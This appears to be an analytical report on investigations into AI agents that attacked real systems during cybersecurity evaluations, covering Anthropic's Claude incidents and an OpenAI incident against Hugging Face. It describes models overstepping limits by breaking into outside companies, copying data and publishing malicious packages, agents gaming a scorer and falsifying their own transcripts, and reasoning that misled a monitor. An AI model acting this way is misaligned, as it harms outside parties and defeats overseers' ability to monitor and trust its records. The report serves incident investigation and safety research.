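The failures happened during cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that neither company noticed until late July. OpenAI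 had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 test runs.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it took a real company with almost the same name for its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it copied user data and deleted an account. | It lost access to the system. |
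| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a security firm's database. | The session timed out while it was preparing another package. |
| An internal research model | It lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an outside company's system. | It recognised a real company's name and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but the command failed. It later entered an outside machine. | It used up its allowance of text. |

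Anthropic found the case in the last row only in August. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while assembling material for an upcoming investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Two explanations in six weeks

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic reasoned that because the models had been told nothing was real, they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise.

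In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic suspected two faults in the models as well but left open how much the models had understood. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) confirmed both faults. One was biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, in which they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

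Most of the new evidence in those six weeks came from experiments. The transcripts had not changed, and the July post had already reported that Mythos 5 called publishing its package on the real internet "NOT okay" and then convinced itself not to worry.

| What Anthropic suggested in July | What the re-runs found |
|---|---|
| The models acted on a sincere and arguably reasonable belief that they were in a simulation. | Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 voice more doubt but did not change what it did. |
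| A prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. | A reminder of the limits lost much of its effect within three turns. |
| The newest model stopped by itself once it saw that its target was real, which was encouraging. | It stopped in only 5.5 percent of re-runs from the same point. |

The two explanations are compatible. Either a sealed environment or a more careful model would have prevented the harm, just as either a correct label or a confirmation prompt might have saved the retailer's database. The July version suited Anthropic better, because a setup mistake in a partner's test is little evidence about the product Anthropic sells. The company later published a less flattering account, which counts in its favour, although by then it had also agreed to let METR see the transcripts.

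### Reading the chain of thought

The July explanation came mainly from Mythos 5's own reasoning. Anthropic later counted how often that reasoning described the results of the model's actions as simulated or real. It described them as part of a simulation in 72 percent of cases and did not address the question in 27 percent. It clearly described them as real in only three cases, or about 1 percent.

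These counts show what Mythos 5 wrote, which may not be what drove its actions. The written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic gave the transcript to a language model used as an automated monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of the actions. Given only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The repeated statement that everything was simulated had led the monitor to conclude that no harm was being done. An auditor could guard against this by having one person read the actions alone before anyone reads the model's reasons for them.

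### Questions inserted into the transcript

Anthropic also cut off the transcripts at many points, inserted a question as though a human operator had interrupted, and sampled the model's answers. It warns that the wording of the question affects the answer. In 75 percent of samples, Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission to access the real company's system. When it was then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no such permission.

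Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. If two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of a belief, but we cannot tell which from the contradiction alone.

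The answers also changed over the session. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly accepted a risk. But the rate later rose again to about 40 percent, just after the software summarized the long session. The summary added no new facts about the outside world, so the model's answers evidently depended on how its context was written as well as on the evidence in it.

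#### The same evidence out of context

In another test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real, whereas the model had called 1 percent real during the incident.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 79 percent came from direct questions and the 1 percent from unprompted remarks. But silence does not explain the gap, because the model took no position in only 27 percent of cases and called about 1.4 percent of the rest real. The internal research model is a better comparison, because it spent part of its session openly debating whether the internet was real. During that part, it labelled 31 percent of the evidence real, while separate copies of it labelled 66 percent real.

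Part of the gap could have a less damaging explanation. The copies saw none of the preceding context, which in the incident included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions will doubt evidence that contradicts them. To separate trust from bias, an investigator could show a fresh copy each result with the original prompt, but without the model's earlier reasoning and actions. If the copy still called most of the results real, the bias would have come from what the model did during the session and not from what Anthropic told it.

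The retailer's expert could use the same test to check the developer's claim that the label "staging" misled its agent. The expert could show the recent orders from the live database to fresh instances of the agent, with and without the label, and ask whether the orders came from a test copy. If the instances recognised the data as live despite the label, the developer's explanation would be much weaker.

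### Resampling edited transcripts

Anthropic edited one part of a transcript, restarted the model from that point and recorded what it did. This method, called resampling, does not depend on the model's description of itself.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic chose two moments: action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic edited the latest results to look more real or more artificial, then let the model continue for five turns. When the results at action 67 showed signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs either way.

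This is the most direct evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. But a model told that a target "might be real" can still think it probably isn't. When Anthropic added a line saying the machine was live on the public internet, no run published the package by the original route, although 22 percent looked for a simulated place to put it. Mythos 5 therefore responded to certainty that the target was real but not to serious doubt about the simulation, which fits recklessness better than either an innocent mistake or a deliberate attack on a target it knew to be real.

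The explanation is different for Opus 4.7, which had written that the company was real. Stronger evidence of that therefore made little difference, and the model acted against the company in 69 percent of runs before the edit and 67 percent after. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and in most of those runs the model only read data. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero. For Opus 4.7, the re-runs largely support Anthropic's July statement that the model took the real company for a permitted part of the exercise.

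#### How long a reminder lasts

None of the original prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Near the points where Mythos 5 had done harm, Anthropic inserted a message telling it to deal only with the systems named in its task.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity soon outweighs the instruction. The result casts some doubt on whether a better prompt would have prevented the incident, because the session had 1,881 actions and an instruction at the start would soon have been far more than three turns old.

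This re-run doesn't settle the matter because Anthropic inserted the reminder after the model had already gone astray. A model given clear limits at the start may never go astray. To test that, an investigator would have to restart the task with a corrected prompt.

#### Limits of the method

Anthropic gives the same warning about resampling in general. Every restart inherits the earlier part of the transcript, so some of the misconduct in the re-runs may continue misconduct that was already there. Waymo's simulated driver similarly inherited its car's speed. The 45 percent rate at action 67 applies to a model that had already been using the real internet for dozens of actions, so it would be wrong to quote it as the rate for a fresh session.

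When a re-run lasted several turns, another Claude model invented the result of each action. Those results may contain errors or oddities that the real internet would not, and a model that notices them has more reason to think it is in a simulation.

AI models also graded most of the outputs. Anthropic's researchers designed the graders and read many flagged examples but could not check everything, so they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. This is sensible if a grader makes the same errors in both conditions. But the monitor's failure shows that a model's reasoning can sway an AI reader, so an edit that changes the reasoning could also change the grader's errors. Having people grade a sample of transcripts without knowing which version they are reading would show how large the problem is.

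### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the internal research model, the most recent of the three models it had examined by then. The model had recognised that a company was real and stopped without being told to.

For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model at that moment and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in 5.5 percent of the re-runs, so the one good outcome was poor evidence of how it tends to behave.

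A small chance of stopping can still add up over a long session. If each block of ten actions gave the model a fresh and independent 5.5 percent chance, the probability that it would stop within k blocks would be

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵏ

For 100 actions, k is 10 and the result is 43 percent. For 500 actions it is 94 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the model's earlier reasoning is part of its input at every step. Once it has written that the company is part of the exercise, it will probably write that again. The table shows how much the assumption matters. All three rows match Anthropic's result for the first ten actions.

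| Assumption | Stops within 10 actions | Within 100 | Within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every block has an independent 5.5% chance | 5.5% | 43% | 94% |
| Half of the runs have an 11% chance per block, and the other half never stop | 5.5% | 34% | 50% |
| 5.5% of the runs stop at once, and the others never do | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know whether the decisions are independent. Longer re-runs would help to answer this. The stopping rate probably also varies with what the model has just seen, since it fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one. The model might be very unlikely to stop in a later stretch of the session that lacks such a clue.

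Anthropic also wrote the opening of the model's next thought. Every run stopped when the opening said the company was real, and none stopped when it said the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, 14 percent of runs stopped, compared with 5.5 percent when nothing was inserted. The neutral opening works like the placebo in Canale and Soulis's experiments with failed agents. Its result suggests that inserting text can change the outcome even when the text has no bearing on the question, so the effect of the other two openings should be measured from 14 percent.

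### Looking inside the model

The fourth method examines activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into paragraphs of ordinary language and another that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these (19 percent), the first tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation and 8.2 percent in comparable text.

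Both results hint that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the translating tool's output can include fabrications, and the other tool only scores single words. Anthropic does not report how often the translating tool detects a "real" environment when a model is working in a simulated one, so the 19 percent has no baseline. The tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text.

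Anthropic treats these findings as weak support. It trusts the chain of thought and the inserted questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is a little surprising, since the company had drawn wrong conclusions from the chain of thought in July. Resampling deserves more weight as evidence of what would have changed the model's behaviour, because it measures behaviour directly.

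### The sandbox reconstruction

All of these methods start from a few transcripts. Anthropic built sandbox reconstructions to find out how often the behaviour occurs from a fresh start. In these reconstructions, an AI auditor invents the network, websites and people that the model encounters. In the main scenario, the model's task had no solution within its stated limits.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of runs. The rate was 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether each model had 150 runs or all eight models shared 150, which would be about 19 each if split evenly. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5 would be about 24 to 39 percent with 150 runs, or 15 to 53 percent with 19. In either case, Mythos 5 has a clearly higher rate than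 the other two, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are too close to rank.

The two newest models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but more often than two older models in the same test, Opus 4.6 (21 percent of runs) and Opus 4.7 (22 percent). Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 percent. Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad, so the improvement on it doesn't show that the problem is shrinking.

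The sandbox is also relevant to the July suggestion about clearer prompts, because it stated the limits of the task and Mythos 5 broke them in most runs. That makes it less likely that a sentence about scope would have been enough, although the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic believes the sandbox's rates are higher than a fixed environment would produce, and does not know how often real users create such conditions.

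#### The model may be right that the sandbox is fake

During the incidents, the models mistakenly wrote that the internet was simulated, and they often wrote the same thing in the sandbox, where it was true.

| | The model concludes that the setting is fake | The model concludes that the setting is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Real internet** | This was Mythos 5's error. Harm here is harm to real people. | The model should stop. |
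| **Sandbox** | The conclusion is correct, so harm here may not predict harm elsewhere. | The sandbox has worked, and harm here would be strong evidence of misalignment. |

Anthropic found no severe harm in the bottom right-hand box. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The newer models also did severe harm only when they stated the environment was fake.

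The sandbox runs do not settle whether the models would behave well with real targets. Mythos 5 also called real targets fake, so its good behaviour towards things it calls real may offer little protection. When a model called a sandbox target fake, the runs do not show whether it had noticed a flaw in the imitation or merely reached a convenient conclusion that happened to be true. Anthropic did not repeat its detailed experiments on these runs to find out.

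A developer could exploit this ambiguity. If its agent deletes a database in the sandbox, the developer can argue that the agent knew it was being tested, but if the agent does no harm, the developer can present the same sandbox as realistic.

One way to avoid the problem is to grade the reasons instead of the conclusion, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did after another incident involving Mythos 5.

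### The British investigation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

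AISI held the transcripts, so it did not depend on Anthropic for a record of what happened. But it had a stake in the findings, because its own test had let the model reach the public. It worked closely with Anthropic, and the two published separate analyses on the same day in October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the software makes when a session grows too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model resume its task, with an AI simulating the results, or asked it about the situation. As the edits accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. After the researchers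 added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

They also listed 15 kinds of argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking that the person was simulated, and judged them all invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument favoured a simulation. If the model had only been careless, some of its errors should have favoured a real person.

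This works even in a sandbox, because an argument can be bad even when its conclusion is true. It depends on the judgement of the people who draw up the list, so outsiders should be able to see the list, and AISI published its own.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. It can distort a result in either direction. A model may do more harm than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and that no one will be hurt, or less if it suspects that somebody is testing its alignment.

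Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, counting how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows their results alongside those of Anthropic, which counted a wider range of harmful actions in its sandbox.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
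| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in both sandboxes, so that finding is fairly solid. Mythos 5.1's rate is about a hundred times higher in one sandbox than in the other. The wider definition must explain part of this difference, and scenario design may explain much of the rest. A court that heard only one of these rates would get a very incomplete picture.

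Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the much better-looking AISI figures for Claude models after Mythos 5 to better alignment, because the newer models may only have become better at recognizing this kind of test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the later models did so much more often.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the other distortion. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but nobody can tell how many of those attempts it would have made on the real internet. AISI therefore left it out of the re-runs of the original incident. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24 percent of its runs, and the other models each did so in less than 10 percent, so sandboxes may become less informative as models improve.

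METR (2026) had already recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness in March, months before the summer's disclosures, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. It suspected that similar misbehaviour had gone undetected. An early version of that model had broken into an outside system in January, and nobody noticed until August.

A developer that offers a sandbox result should report how often the model wrote that it was in a test, with separate failure rates for runs with and without such statements. These figures will not identify runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't write so. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 went wrong on the real internet partly because a test can also look like reality, and investigators will probably never be certain which one a model thought it was in.

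### Newer models on an old transcript

Anthropic also restarted the old transcripts with newer models. Where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 itself declined to go ahead in about 23 percent of re-runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined in the internal research model's transcript, so one transcript is a poor basis for judging a model.

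These runs show what a newer model would do if it inherited another model's situation, which may help a customer decide whether to use the newer model. But they cannot show why Mythos 5 acted as it did, because the newer models differ from it in training, abilities and much else. Uber's run of newer software on the data from the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

The re-runs also do not show whether a newer model would cause such an incident. The newer model might never make the choices that led to the point where the re-run starts, or it might go wrong somewhere else. It also has to continue from reasoning that another model wrote, which it may treat differently from its own. Anthropic accepts that a single turn from another model's transcript is not a reliable guide to what the newer model would do.

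The choice of transcripts also biases the comparison against the original models and in favor of the newer ones. Anthropic studied these moments because a particular model had misbehaved there, so even if all its models were equally reliable on average, each would tend to look worst in the transcripts of its own incidents. This bias doesn't account for Mythos 5's poor record, because Mythos 5 also did worst in the main sandbox scenario, where every model started afresh.

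To find a cause in training, an investigator has to change the training and keep the rest as similar as possible. Anthropic came close to this by taking a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continuing its training with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Each average came from 60 simulated runs.

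Anthropic had prepared early versions of such exercises before the release but left them out, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the model version without them more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake. The finding is unwelcome to the company and much more informative about the cause than the re-runs with newer models. It still does not prove the cause, because the score measures a tendency in simulations, not the chance of this incident. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

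### METR's investigation

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the reasoning with the company's description of it. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Repeating the re-runs requires the original models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic never planned to release one of those models.

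METR is supposed to fill that gap. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, covers all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

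METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work this autumn, but neither is a substitute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

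Those terms matter for an incident investigation because, if METR agrees with Anthropic but cannot publish its reasons, readers will have to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting Anthropic's alone, but it does not let a court test the evidence. The most useful thing METR could add is a set of runs that Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic said in July that METR would be able to sample from the models involved. METR could then restart Mythos 5's task from the beginning with clear limits in the prompt, which would test Anthropic's first explanation directly.

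## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the limits of an outside check

Two weeks before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR staff published an investigation of a larger incident at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand transcripts but could not run the model that had caused most of the damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands inside its production systems, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which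 the public can use. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were involved.

### The outsiders' terms

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

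| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was two days. |
| Questions | Which models took part? What were their instructions? What happened, in what order? How did the agents reason? Did they conceal their actions? Did they collaborate? Did the test itself contribute? |
| Period | OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. |
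| Excluded | Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the origin of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysing the data. The researchers could not query the internal model. |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. The researchers could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. |
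| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, except a general description of the scope and terms. |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. |
| OpenAI's report | The researchers did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. |

In the ExploitGym test, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which is impossible for some programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, although a run with only solvable tasks would test this more directly.

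The terms thus let outsiders examine a fault in the test but not how OpenAI had trained its models. OpenAI covered training in its own report, and some of its findings were unflattering. It found that it had rewarded agents for cheating on some training tasks and that cheating became more common as training went on, but the outsiders had no way to check this.

### Testing the developer's selection

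A developer that hands over transcripts has to decide which ones are relevant. OpenAI at first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues tested this selection by picking messages at random from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the selection held roughly 30 percent of the activity.

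For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search for transcripts that mentioned the board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the enlarged set. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the researchers estimate that they had a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

An auditor can run this test whenever two records cover the same events. For example, the retailer's expert could pick random commands from the database server's log and ask the developer to find each one in the agent's transcripts. If many of the commands don't appear there, some transcripts are missing.

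The larger set changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan had missed. A two-day investigation would probably not have found the falsification.

The researchers could not restart the internal model, so even a complete set of transcripts would not have let them measure how often it would join such an attack, or test whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. Anthropic had run tests of that kind on its own models. OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and that its own staff could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution, and it preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

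The transcripts also don't show how far the agents would have gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The researchers suspect an outside process shut them down but don't know what it was.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The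 researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

The two explanations call for different counterfactual simulations. An investigator who thinks the agents wanted solutions would remove the solutions from Hugging Face and see whether the attack still happened. One who thinks they wanted to fool the scorer would tell them that the scorer does not read transcripts. OpenAI had in fact never set up a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Someone who had read only OpenAI's report might not think of the second experiment.

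The accounts also seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI did not observe those cases. A court would want an OpenAI engineer to explain under oath which log each statement refers to.

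#### What OpenAI's safeguards would have done

OpenAI also made three claims about what would have happened under other conditions:

- With the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task can fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level.
- An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
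- Its current monitor, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI describes the first two results as preliminary. It does not report the number of runs for any of the three, or the false alarm rate for the reviewer or the monitor. The number of runs matters because a low failure rate takes many runs to confirm. If the models originally compromised other systems in half of their runs, a fall to 1 percent of that level means a rate of 0.5 percent, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 600 runs without a failure.

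OpenAI does not say which model produced the first result. It stopped running the internal model on 25 July, so it may well have used a different one. If so, the result provides little evidence about the model that led the attack.

The claim about the new monitor is only that it would have raised an alert. Showing that it would have prevented the break-in also requires showing how OpenAI's staff would have responded. A security tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which makes a better outcome more likely.

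### A record that the agents had altered

In this incident, the agents changed the record themselves, whereas in most incidents the worry is that the developer might change it. The agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output in the transcript is "SPOOFTEST".

The 96 transcripts with clear falsifications are about 7 percent of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. But the automated search missed several cases the researchers found in other ways, and a more careful falsification would be harder to detect.

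A digital seal on the log would not have helped, because the entry was already false when the logging software received it.

How the false output affects a later replay depends on the replay's purpose. The agent saw the same false output that the transcript shows, so an investigator who restarts the model from that point gives it the right context, as long as that context includes the earlier steps in which the agent set up the deception. If the investigator cuts those steps to shorten a very long transcript, the model may take the output as genuine.

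A sandbox reconstruction is affected more. If it runs the commands in the transcript, it will run some that never ran in the real incident and omit the ones that ran in their place. Its files will then differ from the real ones, and later commands may fail or succeed because of those differences. A replay that only returns stored outputs would finish without any sign of a problem.

Some transcripts also have gaps. When an agent's working environment reset, its recent actions were lost from both its memory and the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later noticed messages under its name that it did not remember writing. An investigator could restart that agent with the right context and still not know what it had done during the gap.

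#### Reconstructed times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times, one by one, and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easier to predict.

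A timing error of a minute hardly matters when an investigator restarts one agent, because its transcript already contains whatever it had read. It matters more in a reconstruction of the whole group, because the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. To find out whether the attack would have happened if one agent had not posted the stolen credentials, an investigator has to work out which agents read that message and what each of them did before and after. If the timing is off by a few minutes, an agent that had the same idea independently can look like one that copied it.

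The researchers had this problem themselves. At least three agents seem to have falsified commands before the agent whose method spread on the board did, and one possible explanation is that the estimated times are wrong.

#### The model that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of text fragments long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) calls this reliance on AI a paradox of such investigations. Relying on AI was more of a problem than usual here because Sol had also powered some of the attackers.

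The researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a follow-up review, another copy of Sol suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

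This weakens the reassuring findings most. Wijk and colleagues report only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive humans, and OpenAI reports much the same. If both relied on OpenAI's models to search the transcripts, both could have missed the same evidence. If investigators then used Sol's summaries to choose where to restart the agents, the bias would carry over into later replays, and they might never test the worst moments. If OpenAI gave outsiders access to the transcripts, a model from another company could repeat the search, and people could read a random sample without seeing any summary.

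#### Records outside OpenAI

Other companies hold evidence that neither the agents' falsifications nor OpenAI's choices would have changed.

| Holder | What its records could correct |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Which commands reached its servers and when, whatever the transcripts show |
| Modal, a cloud company whose customer's machine the agents used as a relay | When the relay was active and where it sent traffic |
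| An unnamed storage company | Which files the agents uploaded, and when |
| JFrog, which makes the software that hosted the message board | Whether the flaws that the agents appeared to exploit really exist |

Outside companies have done some of this checking. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had independently found the same storage account and already replaced two of the stolen credentials. JFrog helped reproduce the software flaws. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

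Wijk and colleagues' times for the main events closely match OpenAI's. They put the first successful file theft at around 04:40 on 11 July and the first command on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00, while OpenAI gives 04:38 and 16:07. The accounts are not fully independent, because the researchers took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

Outside records also have limits. A falsified command that affected only the agent's own machine would leave no trace at Hugging Face. No outside log contains the agents' reasoning, so the dispute about their motives depends entirely on OpenAI's transcripts.

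### Anthropic's imitation

Anthropic built a simplified version of the incident for its September assessment of its own models. It told a model that it was in a cybersecurity test and gave it a task with no honest solution. The only way to get the flag was to attack a simulated Hugging Face. The model could find a message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

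Eight of Anthropic's models never carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38 percent of runs, with an error range of roughly 26 to 52 percent. The ordinary Opus 4.8, one of the eight, differs from the variant mainly in that training, so the result supports the hypothesis that rewarding a model for cheating makes this kind of attack more likely. OpenAI also found that cheating rose while it trained its models, which fits the same hypothesis.

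But the experiment shows only one way to produce the attack, and the attack at OpenAI may have come about in another way. OpenAI trained its internal model differently, to be very persistent and to work with other agents. It redacted part of what the outside researchers wrote about that training. OpenAI suspects that the teamwork training helped lead agents to use improvised message boards. Anthropic's imitation did not vary persistence or teamwork separately. It also used notes written in advance, while OpenAI's agents answered questions, handed out assignments and pressured each other.

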